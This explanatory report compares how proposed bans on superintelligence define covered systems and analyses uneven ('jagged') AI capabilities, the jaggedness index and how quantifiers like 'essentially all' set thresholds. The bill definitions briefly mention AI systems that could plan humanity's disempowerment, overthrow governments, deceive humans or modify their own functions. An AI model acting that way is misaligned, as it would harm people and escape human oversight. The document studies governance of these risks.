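# Uneven AI capabilities and the "essentially all cognitive tasks" threshold in proposals to ban superintelligence

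## The proposed bans and the systems they define

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human mental ability. The word generally refers to something beyond both current models and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), also theoretical, which could match human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several leading AI companies have said they want to build superintelligence. Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed banning it before it is built, through an open letter, a draft treaty, a bill in the US Congress and another in the British Parliament.

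The proposals define the systems they would ban in quite different ways. The open letter counts the tasks at which a system outperforms people. The British bill makes no comparison with people and instead considers what a system could do to the state. Counting tasks is awkward because AI capabilities are uneven, often called "jagged", with systems far exceeding people at some tasks and falling short at others. A system could become superhuman at nearly everything but stay poor at a handful of things, so a ban that counts tasks has to specify whether it covers such a system.

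### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, published the open letter *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Early signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The letter calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will proceed "safely and controllably". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

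The one sentence that people sign does not define superintelligence. The familiar wording is in the paragraph above it, headed "Context", which attributes to many leading AI companies the goal of building superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Grammatically, the phrase describes the companies' goal, but most readers will also apply it to the call for a prohibition, as the drafters presumably expected. The call can also circulate without the phrase, as it did in March 2026, when the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a moratorium on new AI data centres. The draft's findings quote Hinton, Bengio and others as calling for the prohibition, but include only the signed sentence.

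The institute has used a second definition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the launch, defined superintelligence as AI capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at seven in ten cognitive tasks would be superintelligence under this definition but would fall far short under the preamble's. The discrepancy does little harm in a petition, whose signatories share an aim and can leave the drafting to others, but it would matter a great deal in a criminal statute.

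The preamble closely resembles a definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The institute does not credit Bostrom, so his influence is an inference from the similar wording. The preamble has "significantly outperform" where Bostrom has "greatly exceeds", and "essentially all" where he has "virtually all". Both definitions exclude a chess program, however strong it is at chess.

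Bostrom wrote of domains, which are wide fields such as strategy or social skill. A system can fail at one odd task within a domain and still be far better than people in the domain as a whole. The Statement refers to tasks, so somebody has to count or excuse each failure separately. Bostrom also limited himself to domains "of interest", which can exclude trivial ones, while the Statement has no such limit.

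### The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the systems it covers by two tests, either of which is enough. The first covers systems that have, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems that could "plan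 and execute" humanity's disempowerment, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government.

The verb "match" lowers the threshold in the first limb to AGI, a system that equals people. The limb also does not specify which people. A model that translates, writes software, explains tax rules and sits university examinations about as well as a competent adult has arguably already matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and on that reading the permanent ban would cover products now on sale.

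Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September with a changed description of superintelligence. Their release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that has sufficient capabilities to "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the same words. The new description drops "match", so a system that merely equals people falls outside the first part. It also requires "most domains" instead of "a broad range of domains or tasks", which specified no share, and no longer mentions easy modification. The second part adds destruction to disempowerment and drops "undermining" the government, a word loose enough to cover a propaganda tool.

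Both wordings come from the sponsors' summaries, but a court would apply the statute itself. The Associated Press received the bill before its release, and its article, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gives a third version. In that version, the first part of the definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, with no mention of how many domains, and the second covers one able to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The words "plan and execute" also appear in the 3 September summary but not in the 23 September release, so the release probably condenses the bill's language. Arguments that rely on the difference between "most" and "a broad range" should allow for the possibility that the summaries may not match the bill's wording.

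The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the trigger for the pause at 10^25 operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model that involves no comparison with people. A further provision bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Individuals who violate the bans would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

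The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. Landes lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, with both versions still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 and could reword the definition then.

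### The Sobel bill in the United Kingdom and a draft treaty

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. The bill's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers any AI system that can do serious damage to British security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" what the bill calls "relevant human authorities". The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This is an outcome definition, which identifies a system by what it could bring about. It does not compare AI with humans,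 list tasks or specify how many tasks a system must be able to do.

Under ControlAI's draft, an individual who intentionally or recklessly works towards a system that meets this definition could go to prison for life, and a company could pay a penalty of £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also has ministers restrict "precursor skills", including breaking into computer networks and acquiring money without meaningful human direction, and it makes automated AI research a separate offence.

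Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an MP rather than the government introduced it. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that a ban is not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

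The second reading of Sobel's bill, at which MPs would first debate its principle, was due on 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That debate very probably did not happen. Six days later the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a general debate on the risks of advanced AI, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first on regulating such systems in the Commons chamber. At the end of November Burnham proposed an international agreement on four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good, and do not include a prohibition on superintelligence.

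The draft treaty came first, in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a model text for governments, written by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. It defines superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system with gaps in its abilities would still qualify if those gaps did not prevent it from doing this. The agreement would also limit AI research, and it relies heavily on such limits because it would be unsafe to wait and see whether a system met the definition.

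### The wordings compared

| Text | Comparison with people | What the system could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest" | No test | Bostrom |
| Statement, preamble, October 2025 | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No test | Future of Life Institute |
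| Statement, operative sentence, October 2025 | No test | No test | Future of Life Institute |
| Press release for the Statement | "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks" | No test | Hardin |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Cognitive performance far above the human level | Plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Scher and colleagues |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Or: plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Sanders and Casar |
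| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September 2026 | "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" | Or: "destroy or disempower humanity" | Orlando Advocate |
| Sobel bill, 8 September 2026 | No test | Seriously damage UK security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities | Mondaq |

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases it should leave alone and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should catch. A single rule can be both. The Sanders–Casar wording of 3 September would be over-inclusive if it banned an AI office assistant that drafts letters and summarises reports as well as a good clerk and could not threaten anyone. The Statement's preamble would be under-inclusive if it left alone a system that could shut down a country's power grid because that system still loses to people at a fair number of harmless puzzles.

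Both judgments depend on the rule's purpose, and the Statement's preamble lists several worries: economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security and human extinction. A system that does most office work better than most office workers is clearly a case for the ban if the worry is obsolescence, but it may pose no risk of extinction. The Sobel bill has a narrower purpose, the security of the state, and its definition follows from that purpose more directly than a definition based on counting tasks would.

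The Statement's preamble is still the best-known description of what a ban would prohibit. As a legal definition, it would set an all-tasks threshold, covering a system only once it outperforms humans at all, or essentially all, cognitive tasks. Four parts of this wording would need interpreting before anyone could apply it.

The phrase "essentially all" allows some exceptions, but it does not specify how many or how to tell a trivial exception from one that matters.

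The word "cognitive" excludes physical work, but surgeons and electricians use judgment and manual skill together, so someone would have to decide whether their tasks count as cognitive.

Applying the "essentially all cognitive tasks" threshold requires a list of tasks. Whoever writes the list can change whether a given system meets the threshold by splitting one activity into ten entries or merging ten into one.

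"Outperform" looks like the simplest of the four, but it has two qualifiers, "significantly" and "all humans". A system may beat the average professional but lose to the world champion, or beat the champion on speed but not on quality. At some tasks the best people already achieve a perfect result, which leaves no room to outperform them.

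## Uneven capability profiles

AI systems have uneven capability profiles, and the tasks they fail at often look easy. If a system's abilities all rose together, the exact wording of an all-tasks threshold would matter little, because the system would overtake people at nearly every task at about the same time.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the previous year's best models got about half the questions right on a test of PhD-level knowledge but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She thought her three-year-old could do the line task within a year, if the child couldn't already.

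The pattern is usually called "jagged", a term that goes back to a 2023 field study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the management scholar Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They described a "jagged frontier" because people's sense of how hard a task was did not predict whether AI could do it. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence". The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) quotes his contrast with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly wrote in *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay for The Yale Review, that a person who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, but an AI system may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with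 another that a person would consider equivalent.

### Measuring a profile

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to quantify how uneven a model's capabilities are.

One method for assessing AI capabilities starts from a list of abilities, which an assessor could draw up in several ways. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, has only ten to twenty main entries if it follows the leading psychological theories, but nobody has established that a high score on it predicts useful work. Practical skills, such as writing and coding, are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. A list could also follow what people use AI for, though this changes with the economy and lags behind what systems can do.

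Each ability needs a human baseline, either the average adult or the average expert. People are also better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people in general, and as jagged only to the extent that they differ.

The next step converts the model's result on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's own results vary.) For a model's result x, a human average μ and a human standard deviation σ:

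z = (x − μ) / σ

A computer that multiplies a million times faster than anyone would have an enormous z-score, which would swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit, for instance 3, so that anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. The clipped scores together form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z′ is the clipped score for a task and z̄′ is the average of them:

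J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

They worked this out for two Google models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's result | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
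| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.5 from that average, so J is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average rises to 1.38 and J falls to 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as the model becoming smoother, because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. But it had almost no room to improve on the mathematics, where a perfect score of 15 gives a z-score of only 2.50. The example also uses experts as the baseline for mathematics but people in general for the puzzles. Using ordinary adults for both would have made the mathematical peak much higher. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

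The index has more serious limits as a guide to when a ban should apply. If human results follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the average, which is over ten million people worldwide. A score clipped at 3 therefore can't distinguish a system that beats nearly everyone from one that beats everyone, and the wording in the Statement on Superintelligence is "all humans". J also measures how much a system's scores vary across tasks, not how high they are. A system that reached the clipping limit on 99 tasks and fell one standard deviation below the human average on the hundredth would have a J of about 0.4, much lower than either Gemini model's, but it would still fail a threshold that required it to beat people at literally every task. A system that was slightly worse than people at every task, by the same margin, would have a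 J of zero.

The lowest point of the profile corresponds best to an all-tasks threshold. Morris and colleagues call this point the floor and suggest using it to define how close a system is to AGI.

Morris and colleagues' conclusions about safety are mostly hypotheses. A system that is very strong in coding or science but has little awareness of context could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. But severe weaknesses may also make a system safer, because a specialist that can't carry out a plan across several fields depends on people to fill the gaps. The researchers want AI companies to track a system's weakest abilities, its floor, as well as its peaks. Companies' safety frameworks currently look for peaks in particular hazardous skills, but a complicated attack, such as one with a biological weapon, requires reasoning, coding and specialist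 knowledge together. A rising floor suggests that a system is acquiring that combination.

They recommend that governments track which peaks are rising fastest, so that operators of power grids and banks, for example, have time to prepare for a jump in automated discovery of software flaws. They expect uneven systems to complement workers and smoother ones to replace them, perhaps quite suddenly once the machines become cheaper. They also think systems with peaks in the right places could transform society long before the floor reaches general human level. If so, a ban that applied only to systems whose floor had reached that level would not cover the ones that caused the transformation.

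### Systems in late 2026

AI models are now very capable in their strongest areas. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic claims that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A few weeks later Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Mathematicians normally take a long time to accept such a proof, so his report is best treated as provisional.

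Most office work on a computer seems far easier than number theory. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark from Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, tests AI systems on 108 tasks on a real computer desktop, such as submitting an expenses claim or filling in a visa application. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) explains that a system has to carry information between applications and keep up with changes until the whole job is done.

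Graders check an average of about 27 points per *OSWorld 2.0* task. The partial score is the average share of those points that a system gets right, while a full completion requires all of them. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that when the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. By 23 November, the top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark was Claude Opus 5, with 44.33% fully completed and a partial score of 77.67%. These two figures imply that it earned about 60% of the available points on the tasks it did not complete, which on a task such as an expenses claim would mean the work had to be redone.

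The 44.33% score should be treated with caution. The same leaderboard, run by project partner Snorkel AI, lists another run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting with only 31.43% and does not explain the difference. The two runs may have used different releases of the benchmark, since Steel.dev, which collects results from many sources, warns that the June and August releases have different tasks and grading. Scores for newer models are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported 72.6% for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score, and Steel.dev lists it as coming from a subset of the tasks. Anthropic reported 41.7% for full completion by Claude Fable 5.1, but that run used modified tasks and grading.

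Snorkel AI and the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* report results for the newest models on other benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 65.5% | 56.3% | 69.9% | Hindustan Times |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | not given | 51.4% | Hindustan Times |
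| Controlling a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) | 29.8% | 27.6% | 64.9% | Hindustan Times |
| Building financial models in spreadsheets (MBABench 2.0) | 15.8% | 7.9% | not given | Snorkel AI |

Scores in the same column aren't directly comparable, because the people who write each test decide how hard it is. GPT-6 Astra isn't necessarily four times better at software than at spreadsheets, since 15.8% on a very hard test might be higher than most accountants would score. This is why Morris and colleagues need human baselines. Comparing scores across a row is safer. Between one version of Fable and the next, the software score rose by about 14 points and the robot control score by about 37, so progress is uneven too.

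Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, defined AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He judged that the model was "almost" there but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He found that these gaps were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe.

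### Why the profile is uneven

Training data partly explains the unevenness. Language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which the economist Robin Hanson considered a plausible reason why they write essays so well (*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Overcoming Bias). Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder for them to get. Toner described a laboratory scientist with 40 or 50 years of experience building and repairing equipment, who could advise a colleague over a video call. Giving this advice is remote and apparently cognitive work, but she found it hard to imagine an AI without the hands-on experience doing it well.

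A second stage of training, reinforcement learning, depends on whether a computer can check success automatically. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of examples. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, since its results may take years to appear. Toner's more everyday example was planning a child's summer out of several camps with different dates, reviews and friends attending, which is not very demanding intellectually but is hard to score.

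Memory is another weak point. A model works from its context window, the text available to it at a given moment, and normally keeps nothing permanently between sessions. Toner contrasted a software project, which a model can take in whole as text, with the work of a colleague who manages finances at Georgetown, which involves several awkward web portals, some out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to call for an exception. Snorkel AI found that even within one long task, systems lost track of information that was not on the screen, repeated earlier work and followed outdated plans.

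Remembering a fact is different from getting better with practice, and current AI systems improve little with practice during use. A new employee who handles expenses claims for a month becomes faster and makes fewer mistakes, while a model is the same on the last day as on the first unless its developer trains it again. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) calls this inability to learn new tasks permanently a major source of jaggedness and suggests it may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

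Perception has been a weakness for much longer. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took much less computation than low-level perception, the reverse of what most people would guess. One of Toner's cases was a Gemini model that ran an online shop and reported a series of bugs in its website, almost none of them real. The model had been clicking in the wrong place and could not tell.

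Weak generalisation may underlie all of these causes. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. This would explain why training on one kind of problem doesn't improve performance on similar ones, and why developers have to address so many gaps separately. The robot results for Fable 5.2 are some evidence against Sutskever's claim, because the model reportedly improved even on tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do. They also count against Hanson's view that physics simulations had so far brought only limited gains, although RoboDojo is itself a simulation and real kitchens and workshops are less orderly.

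### Whether the gaps will close

Mollick's *The Shape of AI* discusses a picture that the writer Tomas Pueyo used to argue that unevenness is temporary. The picture shows human ability as a mostly fixed boundary and AI ability as a jagged shape that keeps expanding. The AI remains relatively bad at some things, but eventually even its worst abilities pass the human boundary. After that, it matters little that the AI is better at mathematics than at running a vending machine.

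Mollick replied that the two shapes may never fully overlap, and his main evidence was memory. He cited scientists who had mapped AI abilities and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory.

He also argued that a small weakness can keep an AI system from finishing a whole job. Researchers had used an AI system to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from many medical studies. The system did in two days what would traditionally have taken about 12 years, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those cases made up less than 1% of the errors, but because of them an expert still had to finish the work.

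Dominic Coey made a related point in *On Jaggedness*, using an economic model in which a job succeeds only if every step does. A system that does nine steps correctly 99% of the time and the tenth only half the time will finish the job about 46% of the time. But Coey drew a less reassuring conclusion than Mollick. Companies have a strong incentive to reorganise work into sequences that avoid the weak step, and an AI could then be superhuman at the new version of the job without having improved.

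Bottlenecks of this kind are good evidence about employment but weaker evidence about capability. A language model can email a study's authors if someone gives it an email account. Mollick's other examples include the time needed to recruit patients for a drug trial and the rule that a human official must review the application. These would also slow down a superintelligence, but they would not stop it from outperforming people at every cognitive task on a list. Someone could accept his account of bottlenecks and still expect an AI to cross an all-tasks threshold.

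Mollick also gave a reason to expect gaps to close. He borrowed the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the single problem that holds back a whole technical system. AI companies look for these problems and concentrate on them, as they did with mathematics. When they solve one, ability can jump. The increase in full completions on OSWorld 2.0 from June to November and the jump in robot control both look like examples of this. He expected many more such jumps, each leaving new gaps where people are still needed, and in late 2026 he still described AI systems as "very jagged".

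Hanson questioned how far AI's strengths will spread to other fields. He compared AI companies to a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and hoped to grow rich by selling mathematical advice. People who are very good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult jobs well, but he doubted that AI does, and he noted that it was not yet improving most jobs outside coding and mathematics by much. If he is right, developers would have to improve AI one field at a time, and its last weaknesses could take a long time to fix.

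Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "closing the gaps". It can mean that an AI's abilities become more even, which would lower J, or that each of them rises above the human level, however uneven they remain. Pueyo's argument and an all-tasks threshold require only the second. Toner expects unevenness to continue, but said AI could still eventually become better than people at most or all things. She was more interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, because laws and institutions would have to cope during that time.

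Morris and colleagues expect AI capabilities to remain uneven, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses.

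## "Essentially all": how exceptions are counted

If AI capabilities stay uneven, any system that a ban might cover will probably still be worse than people at something. Whether the ban covers it then depends on how many tasks the definition requires. The Statement on Superintelligence uses "essentially all". Other definitions of AGI and superintelligence use "all", "virtually all", "the vast majority", "most" or "a broad range". An uneven system could satisfy one of these definitions years before another.

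### The quantifiers in use

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Its definitions of superintelligence describe systems that surpass humans "in all respects", in "every (or almost every)" intellectual sphere, or in "practically every field".

Writers use "essentially all" for different levels of AI. In the chapter "What are AGI and superintelligence?", Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, defines full AGI as a system that can do "essentially all human cognitive tasks" at or above the level of top experts. It uses "all domains" for superintelligence. The institute's Statement, from the same year, uses "essentially all" for superintelligence instead. Aguirre's AGI only has to match top experts, whereas the Statement's superintelligence has to outperform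 them significantly.

People at Google DeepMind have used at least three quantifiers for AGI. Toner, in a 2026 essay arguing that the term is no longer useful, quotes the company's definition as AI that is at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". She also quotes its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who wanted a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes a looser version from Hassabis, "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

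The company's researchers have also published a scale of AGI levels. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a system at the "Competent" level must match the median skilled adult at "most tasks". Higher levels raise the human standard, and a "Superhuman" system must outperform everyone. The paper has a separate scale for generality alone, with the "entire suite of human cognitive tasks" as its top level.

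METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives "the vast majority of cognitive tasks" as the common definition. It also quotes Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which described AI usable in "essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The word "essentially" has therefore appeared in definitions for almost thirty years, and nobody seems to have attached a number to it.

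*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as exceeding what human collectives can do across "a very broad spectrum of tasks". The phrase doesn't specify what share of tasks, but the comparison is demanding because outperforming a large organisation is much harder than outperforming one person.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects AGI as a policy threshold, partly because a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI if it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. Yet it defines superintelligence as vastly exceeding humans at "virtually all tasks". That phrase isn't limited to cognitive tasks, so being unable to fold clothes or drive would also count against a system under this definition.

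| Quantifier | Wording | Term defined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | "across all domains" | Superintelligence | Keep the Future Human |
| All | "entire suite of human cognitive tasks" | Fully general AI | *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* |
| Essentially all | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute |
| Essentially all | "essentially all human cognitive tasks" | Full AGI | Keep the Future Human |
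| Virtually all | "virtually all domains of interest" | Superintelligence | Bostrom |
| Virtually all | "virtually all tasks" | Superintelligence | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| Vast majority | "vast majority of cognitive tasks" | AGI | METR |
| Most | "most economically valuable work" | AGI | OpenAI, quoted by METR |
| Most | "most cognitive tasks" | AGI | Google DeepMind, quoted by Toner |
| Broad range | "a very broad spectrum of tasks" | Superintelligence | Genewein and colleagues |

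Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra complaining that people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" in "massively different ways". Politicians sometimes omit such phrases. Axios quotes Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which compares the system with every person but leaves open how many tasks it must do better.

### Crossing times

A task's crossing time is the date an AI system first outperforms humans at it. For a list of N tasks, let T₁, …, T_N be the crossing times, with Tᵢ infinite if AI never outperforms humans at task i. Each quantifier gives a date, D, on which the threshold is met.

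Under "all", D is the latest crossing time on the list:

D = max(T₁, T₂, …, T_N)

Only the hardest task determines the date D. A system could win 199 of 200 tasks on its first day without bringing D any closer, and if any task's crossing time is infinite, so is D.

A threshold of "at least q per cent" depends on a quantile, the value below which a given share of results falls. (The median is the 50% quantile.) Sort the crossing times from earliest to latest and take the one in position k:

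k = q × N / 100, rounded up

D = the k-th earliest crossing time

For 95% of 200 tasks, k is 190, so the system meets the threshold when it wins its 190th task. The ten hardest tasks don't affect the date, even if AI never wins any of them. "Most" works the same way, with k just over half of N, and so does "essentially all", with q somewhere close to 100. "A broad range" doesn't fit the formula because it describes how varied the tasks are without setting a share.

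These rules count every task equally. A weighted rule gives each task i a weight wᵢ, such as its share of all working time, so that the weights add up to 100%:

D = the earliest date t at which the weights of all tasks with Tᵢ ≤ t add up to at least q

OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is probably a weighted rule, because if work is measured in money, an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing.

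A weighted score can be high even when a model completely lacks an important ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10%, against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information and keep it. A later model with full marks in the other nine abilities and still zero for memory storage would score 90%, although it could not retain anything it learned on the job.

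Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only a score of 100% as AGI. But a system must pass every task to score 100%, so the weights no longer matter and the threshold becomes "all" rather than "essentially all."

All three formulas assume that a single system outperforms people at the tasks and keeps its lead. If one company's model outperformed people at 100 of the 200 tasks and a rival's model did so at the other 100, AI would outperform people at all 200 tasks, but neither model would have crossed an "all" threshold.

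### A list of 200 tasks

A hypothetical list has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten domains. By year 3, a system outperforms people at all 180 tasks in nine of the domains. Over the next seven years, it surpasses them at 19 of the 20 tasks in the tenth, adding two a year in years 4 and 5 and three a year from year 6 to year 10. It never surpasses them at the last task.

In year 5 the system has won 184 tasks, or 92%, and its 16 failures are all in one domain. Suppose also that those 16 tasks take up 30% of the time people spend on all the tasks in the list, divided equally among the 16.

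| Rule | Position in year 5 | Verdict in year 5 | First triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 184 of 200 | Not covered | Never |
| At least 95% of tasks | 92% | Not covered | Year 7 |
| At least 90% of tasks | 92% | Covered | Year 3 |
| Most domains | 9 of 10 | Covered | Year 3 or earlier |
| Every domain, by winning over half its tasks | 4 of 20 in the weakest | Not covered | Year 8 |
| At least 90% of working time | 70% | Not covered | Year 9 |

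The system is the same in every row. Whether a ban covers it in year 5 depends only on how the drafters count. They can keep the 90% figure and still change the answer by counting working time instead of tasks.

The 92% also doesn't show where the failures are. If the sixteen failures were spread evenly over the ten domains, each would have one or two, and the system would be better than people at nearly everything in every field. Here they are all in one field, where people are still ahead at four-fifths of the tasks. If that field were negotiation, for example, few people would describe the system as superior at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, even at 92%. By year 10, with a single failure left, few would deny that it was, so people could reasonably disagree only about the years in between.

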